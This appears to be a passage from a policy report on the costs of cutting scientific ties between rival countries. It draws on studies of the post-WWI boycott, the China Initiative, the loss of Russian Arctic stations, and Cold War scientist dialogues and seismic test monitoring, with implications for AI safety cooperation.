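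Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of enemy research lost about twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3%. Productive scientists also lost far more papers than unproductive ones.

Citations to new enemy research fell by about 85% relative to research from home, but citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall disproportionately. This suggests that scientists were not reading the new work, rather than reading it and refusing to cite it, since a scientist who was boycotting German names would presumably have stopped citing the old papers too. The results also held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas, and when they allowed for each country's war deaths.

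The study can't show what the boycott would have done without the war. Output in the dependent fields fell when the fighting began and, relative to other fields, had not recovered by 1930. Scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries also seem to have lost some output, and on the strictest measure their loss is not statistically distinguishable from that of scientists who had relied on research from enemy countries.

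Today a boycott would not keep a journal from Harvard for 500 days, because its papers would be online. The finding about the top 1% probably applies better now. If most of the loss comes from being cut off from a small amount of excellent work, then a break with a country at the frontier of AI, such as China, does much more harm than a break with one behind it, such as Russia.

### The China Initiative

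The China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, produced only 77 known cases. Few included espionage charges, and many concerned researchers who had not disclosed Chinese posts or income while holding American grants. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began its own investigations of scientists with undisclosed foreign ties.

The effects went well beyond the people under investigation. In a 2021 survey of 1,949 scientists at top American universities, 16% of those who had recently done research involving China said they had ended or suspended a collaboration there early or unexpectedly. Most of those scientists cited the China Initiative as a reason.

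Three studies by economists and political scientists have measured how U.S.-China tensions affected research. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) covers more than 113,000 scientists in the United States. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) covers researchers in China, and *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) covers both countries.

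| Study | Group exposed to the tensions | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Scientists in the US with collaborators in China | Scientists in the US with collaborators in other foreign countries | Lower output, above all when weighted by impact |
| Aghion and colleagues | Researchers in China who had written papers with Americans | Researchers in China who had written papers with Europeans | 6% fewer citations and 9% fewer papers in top journals |
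| Flynn and colleagues | Researchers in the US with Chinese names | Similar researchers in the US without Chinese names | 8–11% lower output |
| Flynn and colleagues | Researchers in China who mainly cited American rather than British work | Researchers in China who mainly cited British rather than American work | No clear change by 2019 |

The two studies of China measure different losses over different years, so their results conflict less than they seem to. A chemist in Wuhan who had only read American papers could go on reading them after 2018, but one who had written papers with a laboratory in Boston might lose its advice, samples and equipment. Flynn and colleagues covered the years only up to 2019, too early to see the effect of projects that failed to start in 2018. Aghion and colleagues continued to 2021 and found that the loss of citations, if anything, grew over time.

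Other details in Aghion and colleagues support the explanation that the valuable part of the exchange was tacit knowledge. Chinese researchers who lost American co-authors found as many new ones elsewhere, but the replacements had weaker publication records. The loss also depended on the American's role. In many sciences the last author is the senior scientist who guides the work and supplies the laboratory. Chinese researchers whose American partners had mostly been last authors published 23% fewer papers in top journals, while those whose partners had played supporting roles lost almost nothing.

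Old collaborations also held up better than new ones. After 2018 the Chinese researchers became less likely to publish with a new American co-author, but slightly more likely to publish with one they had known for over five years. CERN's remaining tie with Dubna likewise does more to preserve old relationships than to start new ones.

How much this hurt Chinese science as a whole is far less certain. Among the researchers Aghion and colleagues studied directly, the lost papers in top journals came to about 1% of China's yearly total. That group left out anyone who had worked with both Americans and Europeans, and those researchers were stronger on average. For the whole country, the economists roughly estimated a 20% loss of top-journal papers, or about 60,000 in 2021 instead of 72,000. That estimate assumes every lost American collaboration did as much damage as those lost by the most dependent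 researchers, which is probably too pessimistic. China's output of such papers kept rising throughout.

The United States lost research too. Aghion and colleagues describe their per-researcher estimates as similar in size to those of Jia and colleagues for American life scientists. One line in Aghion and colleagues' conclusion suggests that American researchers were unaffected, but their discussion contradicts it. Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a summary of the Jia study, adds that the United States and China both published less than the rest of the world in the fields most exposed to the NIH investigations.

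Flynn and colleagues differ from the others about the cause. They date the decline among ethnically Chinese researchers in America to 2016, two years before the China Initiative, when anti-Chinese rhetoric rose during the presidential campaign. Output fell by about 8% both for researchers with professional links to China and for those with none. It fell somewhat less for people with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese first names, many of whom were probably born in America. The economists conclude that a sense of hostility caused much of the decline, with or without formal rules.

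A legal exemption meant to protect a safety channel can remove the risk of prosecution, but Chinese-American researchers may still doubt that it is safe to accept an invitation to Beijing.

### Missing stations in the Arctic

The main loss from some cuts is data. Russia has nearly half of the Arctic's land, and its invasion of Ukraine largely cut off Western scientists from the Russian stations in INTERACT, a network of research stations in the far north. Losing stations makes averages across the network less precise. If the lost stations were in places unlike the rest, it also biases the averages, and adding stations elsewhere would fix only the loss of precision.

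In an invented example, the Arctic has two halves of equal size. The soil gives off 10 units of carbon a year in the western half and 30 in the eastern half, so the true average is 20.

1. A network has six stations in the west and four in the east. The plain average of its readings is (6 × 10 + 4 × 30) ÷ 10 = 18. This is slightly too low because the west has too many stations.
2. Scientists can correct that error by giving each half equal weight: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20.
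3. Now the four eastern stations drop out. The average of the remaining readings is 10, half the true figure. Weighting can't help because there are no eastern readings left to weight.
4. The network adds 20 more western stations. The average is still 10, but it now looks more reliable because so many stations agree.
5. Ten years later, emissions in the east have risen to 40. The true average is now 25, and the network still reports 10.

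The error is the missing share of the region multiplied by the difference between the part scientists can see and the part they can't. In step 3, this is 0.5 × (10 − 30) = −10. The error is zero if the two parts are alike, so losing a station does little harm if there is another somewhere similar.

López-Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change*, used computer models of the Arctic's climate, soil and vegetation to compare conditions at a network of research stations with conditions across the whole region. They compared eight variables, including temperature, snow depth and soil carbon. The network was a flawed sample even with the Russian stations. Without them it became markedly worse, and for some variables the error was as large as the change the models project from global warming by the end of the century.

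These errors come from models, which have errors of their own. Satellites still observe Siberia, but they can't easily measure carbon deep in frozen soil, which is one of the things climate scientists most need to know about the region.

Records of AI failures could become biased in the same way. If Western researchers stopped hearing how models fail in Chinese hospitals or factories, more reports from American hospitals and factories would make up for the loss only if the systems and their uses were similar.

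### Keeping military knowledge from a rival

People who favour cutting ties can see many of these figures as good news. If a restriction is meant to slow a rival, a 9% fall in top-journal papers by the rival's researchers is a success. CSIS points out that reducing Chinese access to American research may be desirable for national security whatever its wider effects, though it wants policymakers to understand the drawbacks.

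There is good evidence that contact transfers useful knowledge. Even the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that generally favours contact, describes how China sought cooperation abroad to speed up its modernisation and close technological gaps. The clearest evidence on military links comes from *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), in which the House of Representatives' select committee on China counted some 1,400 recent papers that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had Chinese partners. More than half involved institutions tied to China's defence research and industry. There seems to be little reason for the American defence budget to fund such work.

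It is less clear whether broad restrictions stop such transfers. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian security think tank ASPI, finds that joint research between the two countries in critical technologies peaked in 2019, and concludes that the restrictions "are having an effect". But fewer joint papers may not mean fewer transfers, because Chinese researchers meanwhile strengthened their ties with other countries, from which some of the same knowledge may reach them. The losses that Aghion and colleagues measured were largest in fields such as materials science, energy and chemistry, some of which matter to armed forces, but nobody has separated the military research from the rest.

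Restrictions can also weaken the country that imposes them. Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes after 2016, with a larger drop among graduates of the best universities. They roughly estimate that the United States had lost 5,760 doctoral students from China by 2019. Most seem to have chosen other English-speaking countries rather than China, so China did not gain them directly, but America lost people who often stay to work there. Simon (2026) argues in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* that a more closed America would need large new investments to replace this labour, and sees little sign of them.

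The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* accepts that some research has military uses but prefers narrow protections to broad cuts. A ban on Pentagon-funded work with Chinese weapons laboratories would fit this approach and would barely affect safety research. But the effects of narrow measures spread beyond their targets. The climate around the China Initiative discouraged thousands of scientists whom nobody had accused of anything.

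### Pressure and legitimacy

Cutting scientific ties might also push a government to change its behaviour to regain them, but there is little evidence that this works. The boycott of German scientists took hold after the First World War had ended, so it could not have shortened the war, and when the International Research Council invited Germany to join in 1926, the German academies declined. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), judged about a third of the sanctions they studied at least partly successful, with better results where the demands were modest. But those were mostly trade and financial sanctions, which hurt far more people than a cancelled conference does.

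Scientific isolation is an especially weak threat against a government that already distrusts its scientists' foreign contacts. The Russian government was prosecuting physicists and discouraging conference travel while Western institutions were cutting ties. Losing a famous project might matter more to the government, since such projects bring prestige as well as knowledge, but no study has isolated the effect of science sanctions on Russian policy.

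The argument about legitimacy depends less on results. A physicist may think it wrong to share a platform with an institute that helps to build missiles, and refuse even if the refusal changes nothing. There is at least good evidence that governments value such platforms, since Russia's science minister publicly praised ITER in the fifth year of the war.

Excluding a whole nationality is harder to defend than excluding an institution. The organisers of the Solvay Conferences, which gathered the world's leading physicists, excluded Germans in 1921 and 1924 but made an exception for Albert Einstein, a known internationalist. Einstein declined the second invitation because his German colleagues had not been invited.

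The legitimacy objection also applies more to public events, such as a joint ceremony that a government can show on television, than to private messages about software flaws. It therefore gives little reason to close an incident channel.

### Bills in Congress

Some American legislators want to go well beyond the present rules. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would ban trade in AI technology with China and forbid Americans to do AI research there or with Chinese "entities of concern", which include universities with military ties. Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to $100 million. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. It will lapse when this Congress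 ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on China, proposed the SAFE Research Act. It would deny federal science funding to researchers who had worked in the previous five years with people affiliated with institutions in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that the bill treats as hostile. Writing a paper together or advising a student could count. The House added the proposal to its version of the yearly defence bill in September 2025, but Congress left it out of the final act that December after universities objected. Its supporters can attach it to a later bill.

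The five-year rule could discourage collaboration even if the bill never passes. A young American deciding today whether to write a safety paper with someone in Beijing has to guess how Congress will view it in 2030.

### What the studies leave out

These studies measure neither the harm that cutting ties prevents, such as a rival improving a weapon, nor the loss that matters most for AI safety. Iaria and colleagues counted papers, citations, Nobel nominations and new scientific words that later appeared in patents. The studies of the China Initiative counted papers, citations and careers, and the Arctic study compared data.

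Counting papers gives a useful idea of how much research is lost when scientific ties are cut, but it is a poor guide to the value of a warning. Suppose the world loses 5% of its AI safety papers because of a break with China. Most of those papers would have changed little, but the figure would still be 5% if one of them had contained the only description of how a widely used safeguard fails. Many warnings would never have been papers. If an engineer in Shanghai decides not to write to a counterpart in San Francisco about a dangerous flaw, no database records the decision, and anyone who later investigates the accident may never learn that someone already knew about the flaw.

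## Soviet-American scientists' meetings in the Cold War

American and Soviet scientists met for decades during the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. Participants' memoirs and some Soviet archives, opened in the 1990s, have helped historians trace what these private conversations achieved, which counts of papers and citations can't show. The best-documented case is the argument that missile defences would make both countries less safe. American scientists made this argument to Soviet colleagues in 1964, and in 1972 their governments signed a treaty limiting such defences.

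### How the meetings worked

The physicist Rotblat (2001) recalled that Soviet and Western scientists had almost no contact under Stalin. Preparations for a joint conference began soon after Stalin's death in 1953. They became more urgent the next year, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton. Later conferences were held elsewhere but kept the Pugwash name.

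*The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how a small committee, at first made up of British, American and Soviet scientists, invited people as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. Participants talked in private but issued a public statement of their main findings and recommendations, and the committee sent the proceedings to heads of state. Participants could therefore try out unpopular arguments without the press reporting them, while officials who had not attended still learned roughly what the scientists had concluded.

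By 1962 a conference had 175 participants, too many for a frank conversation, and much of the serious discussion took place in smaller groups. In *Kommunikatoren im Kalten Krieg*, Kubbig (1998) traces one of these groups, a US-Soviet study group on arms control, to a proposal at the 1960 Moscow conference.

The Dartmouth conferences, which began the same year at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, were less technical. *Dartmouth Dialogue*, a page on the Russian co-chair's website, lists scientists, bankers, entrepreneurs and prominent public figures among the participants, but no serving officials. Many participants had held office, however. The Anchorage Daily News (2015) reports that a later American delegation included a former ambassador to Russia and former senior defence officials, and that the Kettering Foundation, a private body in Ohio, paid for the American side. The third conference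 met in Massachusetts in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis.

The two national academies of sciences had a more formal tie. In January 1958 the governments signed an agreement on cultural and technical exchanges. According to the National Academies' *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the agreement provided for a programme between the academies at Soviet request, and the academies set it up the following year. For two decades the programme consisted mostly of visits and joint seminars in ordinary science.

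Participants could not decide anything at these meetings, so they passed ideas to their governments through their own connections. Soviet delegates included senior members of the academy who knew the political leadership. Some American delegates kept in close touch with the White House, partly because this made Soviet colleagues take them more seriously.

### From a conversation to a treaty

In the early 1960s both countries were developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads, and the Soviet Union soon began building an ABM system around Moscow. According to the PIR Center (2024), a Russian think tank, the Soviets usually saw defence as moral and offence as immoral. American scientists had reached the opposite conclusion for two reasons, which a hypothetical example can illustrate.

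Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and either could destroy 700 of the other's in a surprise attack. The victim would still have 300 to retaliate with, which is enough to deter an attack. Now suppose both build defences that can stop 250 warheads. If a country strikes first, only 50 of the other's 300 surviving warheads get through, but if it waits, it may face all 1,000, of which 750 get through. In a crisis, each government would know that striking first was far safer, and that the other knew it too.

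The defences would also speed up the arms race. To get 300 warheads through again after a surprise attack, each country would need 250 more. Its rival would see the extra warheads as a new threat and build more warheads or defences of its own. Since warheads were cheaper than the means to stop them, neither side would end up safer.

At the January 1964 Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet delegation and was a vice-president of the Soviet academy, argued that the Soviet Union should have missile defences (British Pugwash, 2025). By later that year he had become more sympathetic to the American position. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, a case study of unofficial diplomacy, reports that two Americans who met him before and after the change credited informal meetings in between. The scientists had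 met through the large conferences, but persuasion took repeated conversations in smaller groups.

The Americans also proposed a treaty. Von Hippel (1989) writes in *Arms Control Physics* that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, then helped persuade their government. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits on ABMs and a Soviet military official spoke against them in front of foreigners. Their dispute caught the attention of political leaders in Moscow. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the US-Soviet study group.

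Formal negotiations opened in November 1969. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country only two defensive sites, and in 1974 the governments reduced the limit to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### Would Moscow have agreed anyway?

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista made the fullest case for the scientists' influence in his book *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He recalls in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that he was able to use the archives of the Soviet academy, the foreign ministry and the Communist Party's Central Committee. Abrams, in the review *Unarmed Forces* (2001), praises the book for carefully comparing the scientists' role with other explanations. Kubbig, who studied the same meetings, even credits the Americans with radically changing Moscow's position.

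Rani broadly accepts Evangelista's account, but tests each claim it depends on.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Americans changed the minds of Soviet scientists | Millionshchikov's change of view in 1964 | Some Soviet critics of ABMs never attended Pugwash |
| These scientists told Soviet leaders | They had personal and official links to the leadership | Almost no record survives of what they advised |
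| The leaders accepted the argument | They used it in public and in talks with Americans | They may have borrowed American language to ease negotiations |
| The leaders would otherwise have refused | Some may still have hoped for a working defence | Others doubted the technology, and Brezhnev wanted an agreement |

The Americans almost certainly persuaded some Soviet colleagues, but it is much harder to show that this changed the outcome. Rani thinks two accounts of the Soviet leaders are about equally likely. In one, they had already given up on missile defence as unworkable, so a treaty required almost no sacrifice and they would have signed it without the scientists. In the other, they still had hopes for the technology, and the scientists' warnings were crucial.

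Those odds may overstate the scientists' influence, because Soviet leaders also heard the argument from American officials. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed it on the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Some Soviet scientists had reached the same view on their own. Andrei Sakharov, then a senior weapons designer who had never attended Pugwash, urged the party leadership that summer to accept limits on ABMs.

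The disagreement is therefore about whether Soviet leaders needed to hear the argument from people they trusted. A vice-president of the Soviet academy who advises the Soviet Union to stop building defences is more believable than an American defence secretary, who has an obvious motive, particularly if the vice-president used to think otherwise. The scientists probably helped, and may have brought agreement sooner, but this does not make it likely that the treaty depended on them.

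Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, treats experts as just as important but gives the cross-border meetings a smaller part. In his account, American experts did their most important work in Washington, where they convinced their own government, which then made their ideas the basis for negotiations with Moscow.

The treaty also achieved less than it appeared to. Rani doubts that it slowed the arms race much, since the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972 and neither country had been about to build a nationwide defence. Its larger benefit was probably political, because it showed that the two governments could reach an agreement and made later agreements easier.

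It is hard to tell from one case how often unofficial talks change policy. Governments tend to allow such talks when relations are already improving, so the talks can get credit for progress that would have happened without them. Scholars also choose famous cases to study. Rani defends the choice of Pugwash by arguing that a few great successes may account for most of the good that such dialogues do, so a funder should want to know how large a success can be. That is reasonable, but one great success doesn't show what the typical dialogue achieves, which may be very little. Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev praised Pugwash, and it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, but this recognition doesn't settle the matter either, since politicians lose nothing by thanking scientists.

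The ABM case is a better guide to what such meetings can do. The scientists passed on an existing argument that anyone could explain without revealing a secret. Rani found no sign that they invented new policies together or that governments used Pugwash to exchange information about their missile plans. The meetings worked because the same people met often, some of them could reach their leaders, and those leaders already had other reasons to want a deal.

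### One line closes and another opens

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. A month later it banished Sakharov, by then its best-known dissident, from Moscow to the closed city of Gorky. Many American scientists saw his exile as an attack on a fellow scientist. The Harvard Crimson reported that 85 physicists at Harvard and MIT had warned the Soviet academy by telegram that scientific exchanges would suffer. Representative George Brown introduced a bill to limit the exchanges (House Committee on Science and Technology, *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange*, 1980).

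The US National Academy of Sciences, which had made Sakharov a foreign associate in 1973, then suspended new projects and all joint symposia, seminars and workshops with the Soviet academy for six months. Its council voted 10 to 3 for the suspension, according to Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980), and some of the three who voted against it seem to have wanted a longer one. The first meeting affected was in Arizona, on how laser beams interact with matter, and its organisers had invited 20 Americans and 15 Soviet scientists. The council left individual scientists to decide by conscience whether to stay in contact with each other. The US government separately kept some Soviet-bloc scientists out of technical conferences.

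In March, Physics Today (1980) listed several good arguments against a complete break. The two academies could restart exchanges more easily if they kept the framework in place. Most Soviet scientists had no part in Sakharov's exile, and visitors to Moscow could meet dissidents and see how Soviet research worked.

In May 1980, during the suspension, the American academy set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control. It had 16 members under Marvin Goldberger, the president of the California Institute of Technology. Party papers in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) show that the Americans proposed arms control talks to the Soviet academy in June and again in August. The secretariat of the Central Committee approved preliminary talks that December and set them for January 1981 in Moscow.

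The two decisions can be reconciled. The Soviet academy gained prestige and access to American research from ordinary seminars, so cancelling them punished the Soviets with relatively little harm to the Americans. Refusing to discuss nuclear war would have hurt both countries equally. The American academy's members explained the urgency in Science for Peace's *National Academy Of Sciences Resolution* (1982), which calls nuclear war "an unprecedented threat to humanity". Official arms control was also in trouble, as President Jimmy Carter had asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay its vote on SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons.

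The new talks also gave the Soviet government little to boast about. According to the Soviet academy's letter to the party, the American committee wanted to pass recommendations to governments without much publicity. Privacy made the talks easier to defend, but it can't be the whole explanation. The academies could have held quiet seminars on lasers too, and nobody seems to have proposed them. According to the letter, Thomas Malone, the American academy's foreign secretary, also saw the talks as one way to restore the other exchanges. But the Soviet academy wanted the party's approval, so it had reason to make the offer sound attractive.

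The two countries soon disagreed about missile defence again, with their positions reversed. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a space-based defence of the United States, and the Soviet government objected. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (2026), a memoir by three physicists from the two countries, describes how their contacts grew in these years, when tension was higher than at any time since 1962. Those contacts later led to joint monitoring of nuclear tests.

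### Delegates under instruction

Critics of Pugwash in the United States called it a Communist front, and Soviet hard-liners accused it of serving Western imperialism. Eaton made the American charge easier to believe when he told the press in September 1960 that the next conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Sachse writes that the three Americans on the organising committee reacted most angrily. They feared that his open sympathy for the Soviet Union would ruin their reputation for neutrality, and the committee broke with him.

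The charge of state control was more serious, because it was largely true. The Soviet government hoped to use Pugwash for propaganda, decided which of its scientists could attend, and watched those who did. One regular participant worked for the KGB. In 1980 the party secretariat told the Soviet academy to submit for approval the names of its arms control delegates and their instructions.

In 1982, Sakharov wrote to Pugwash from exile, describing the Soviet delegates as "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine". His letter reached the West months too late for the meeting it was meant for. *Two Letters to the Pugwash* (2026), a historian's conference paper, adds that he wanted Pugwash to hold both superpowers to the same standards and to defend persecuted scientists.

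Supporters of the meetings can reply that state control was partly what made the Soviet delegates useful. An independent critic such as Sakharov could speak honestly, but by 1982 he could not influence the government, as Millionshchikov had been able to. Officials who monitored the delegates also had to read American arguments. On missile defence, the Soviet delegates gave up their government's position and adopted an American one, the opposite of what the critics feared. The American government interfered too, though much less. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade some of its scientific advisers to hold separate talks with Soviet colleagues through Pugwash.

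This answers the charge of propaganda well, but it doesn't adequately answer Sakharov's objection. Delegates who needed permission to travel could discuss a danger that worried their own leaders, but they couldn't raise human rights or reveal what their government was hiding. Pugwash had a study group on biological weapons from 1964, yet its meetings neither prevented nor exposed the huge secret programme that the Soviet Union ran after it signed the 1972 ban on such weapons. Outsiders still need an independent way to check reassuring claims made by delegates under government control.

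### After February 2022

The United States suspended official talks with Russia on nuclear stability within two days of the invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian-U.S. Arms Dialogue Remains Uncertain*. Events after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 gave some reason to expect that unofficial meetings would fill the gap. President Barack Obama suspended a joint commission that promoted cooperation between the two governments that year, but in 2015 the unofficial Dartmouth meetings held their first full session since 1990. Smaller Dartmouth groups had continued to meet between those sessions, and by October 2016 the series had reached its 146th meeting, according to Defense One's *Breaking Down US-Russian Distrust With Time, Talk, and Meals* (2016). An American participant wrote for the Kennan Institute that a Russian at a later session asked how they could discuss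 nuclear issues "if we can't even talk with the Energy Department".

*How US-Russian citizens' diplomacy caught fire* (Feldmann, 2021) profiled the Dartmouth conferences in June 2021, before a summit between Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin. There appears to be no public account of a Dartmouth session since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, though small private meetings may have continued.

Pugwash is still active. It produced a report (Pugwash, 2026) for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in June 2026 it held a workshop in Stockholm that led to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026). But it isn't publicly clear how often Pugwash still brings Russians and Americans together, which its activity alone doesn't show because it has members in many countries.

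Some contact has survived elsewhere. *Track II Dialogue A Year After The Summit In Geneva* (PIR Center, 2022) describes an online seminar on the danger of nuclear war that the PIR Center held with a research centre in Geneva in June 2022. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a doctors' organisation founded in 1980, has arranged monthly video calls between Russian and American medical students and young doctors since the summer of 2021. Christ (2026), in *Bridging Geopolitical Divides*, calls it one of very few professional associations that still talk to Russian colleagues. Christ runs the organisation and is not a neutral source, but the withdrawal of Western institutions after 2022 makes the claim believable.

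The 1981 academy talks opened while Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan and the United States was helping to arm their opponents, so Russia's current war can't fully explain why nothing as prominent has appeared today. But the Soviet academy had the party's permission to negotiate, and an American scientist who flew to Moscow faced little criticism from colleagues in Europe. Both conditions are harder to meet now. Video calls between young doctors avoid most of these problems because they need no visas, little money and no official delegation. They may also produce friendships that matter in twenty years, but a medical student in Kazan has nothing like the connections to national leaders that senior Soviet academicians such as Millionshchikov had.

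## Seismologists and the monitoring of nuclear tests

Seismologists could offer measurements, while the physicists who discussed missile defence had only arguments. From 1958, seismologists worked on how one country could detect another's underground nuclear tests. The network that grew out of this work still carries data from stations in Russia to Western governments.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

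In 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva to discuss how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hardest to detect reliably, because an explosion in rock produces seismic waves much like an earthquake's, and thousands of small earthquakes happen every year. Richards and Zavales, in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, find that the most important technical issues were all apparent by 1963. That year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Americans had wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors on Soviet territory, and the Soviets suspected that inspectors would be spies.

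Seismologists mainly use three clues to tell the two apart.

- Depth: anything that starts more than about ten kilometres down is an earthquake, because nobody can bury a bomb that deep.
- First movement: an explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction. In an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground first moves outward at some stations and inward at others.
- Mix of waves: an explosion produces mostly compression waves, which arrive first. An earthquake of similar size produces stronger sideways waves and stronger slow waves along the surface.

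All three clues are harder to read in smaller events, and stations abroad may not record the weaker waves. Monitoring small tests therefore requires instruments fairly close by, often inside the country that might be cheating. A tester could also set off a bomb in a large underground cavity, which in theory can make the explosion look up to about 70 times smaller.

### From magnitude to yield

An explosion's yield is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons of TNT. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. As Ringdal and Marshall (1989) point out, this focused attention on how to estimate the size of an explosion. The usual method starts from the magnitude *m*, which measures the strength of the compression waves on a logarithmic scale:

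*m* = *a* + *b* × log₁₀ *Y*

Here *Y* is the yield in kilotons, *b* describes how fast magnitude rises with yield, and *a* depends largely on the rock at the test site and beneath it. Commonly used values are *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75 for Shagan River, part of the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and *a* = 3.92 and *b* = 0.81 for the American site in Nevada.

Suppose the Soviet Union sets off exactly 150 kilotons at Shagan River, the most the treaty allows.

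1. The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so distant stations record a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18 ≈ 6.08.
2. An American analyst who knows only Nevada works backwards with the Nevada values: (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 ≈ 2.67.
3. A logarithm of 2.67 corresponds to about 465 kilotons, so a legal test looks more than three times too large.

The error arises because the rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy, while the older, colder rock under eastern Kazakhstan lets more of it through. In the 1980s the Reagan administration charged that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, and many seismologists replied that its estimates corrected too little for this difference. The American seismologist Sykes worked on the correction by taking explosions of announced yield from around the world and adjusting their magnitudes to what they would have been at Shagan River.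 But the best check would be an explosion of known size at Shagan River, and only the Soviet government could provide that.

### Twenty years in Geneva

In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva acted on a Swedish proposal and set up what is usually called the Group of Scientific Experts. Governments from both blocs and from neutral countries sent members, most of them seismologists. The group had to work out how countries could exchange seismic data to monitor a test ban. Diplomats would decide whether the result was good enough for a treaty. An American and a Soviet member could therefore agree on how to record a wave's arrival time without agreeing on whether to stop testing.

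For much of its existence, the group had no treaty to work towards. Talks between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain on a full ban stopped in 1980, and two years later the Reagan administration decided not to resume them. The seismologists kept meeting, and the Conference on Disarmament received a progress report on their twenty-first session in March 1986 and another on their thirty-second in August 1991 (Conference on Disarmament, 1986, 1991). They met about twice a year over that period, and Ola Dahlman of Sweden chaired both the twenty-first and thirty-second sessions.

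Much of the group's work was on writing common data formats. National networks had their own conventions for naming stations and recording times and wave heights, so one country's data were of little use to another. The group tested the common formats in three long exercises. In the first, in 1984, countries exchanged simple readings over the telegraph network that weather services used. In the second, in 1991, they also exchanged full recordings of the waves. In the third, which began full operation on 1 January 1995 according to Ringdal (1996), stations sent their data to a single international centre.

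By then governments were negotiating a complete ban, and the group had a working system to show them. Ringdal, the group's scientific secretary, wrote that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the four technologies under discussion, and gave the group most of the credit. Ringdal was not neutral, but the other three technologies had had nowhere near two decades of international trials.

### American instruments in Kazakhstan

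The Geneva group could design a network, but it took a private project to put instruments near a Soviet test site. In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but the US administration refused. The physicist Frank von Hippel recalls in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) that American officials suggested the Soviets might be cheating with small tests in Kazakhstan. They could hardly make that claim about the other Soviet test site, on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, because seismic stations in Norway were monitoring it.

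That October von Hippel met Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet academy, at a celebration of Niels Bohr's centenary in Copenhagen. Velikhov proposed that scientists outside government do the monitoring. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet academy for three seismic stations around each country's main test site.

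Berger, Brune and colleagues record in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that an American team set up the first station on 9 July. The project was private on the American side, but the Soviet leadership formally endorsed the agreement that same day, in a decision titled *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986). It acted on a memo from a group that included the defence minister, a deputy head of the KGB and the minister responsible for building nuclear weapons.

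The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million. The team began with instruments on the surface and planned to put better ones in boreholes 300 feet deep. It expected the borehole instruments to detect explosions of just a few tons at the test site.

Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, criticised the project in public, while other officials in Washington quietly helped it. When Soviet seismologists applied to visit the proposed sites in Nevada, the administration said it would let them do so only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a device for measuring the yield of large explosions. NRDC saw this as an attempt to force the Soviets to discuss the 150-kiloton limit instead of a test ban. The Soviets replied that these seismologists were the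 wrong delegation for such a demonstration, and the seismologists had to choose sites without seeing them.

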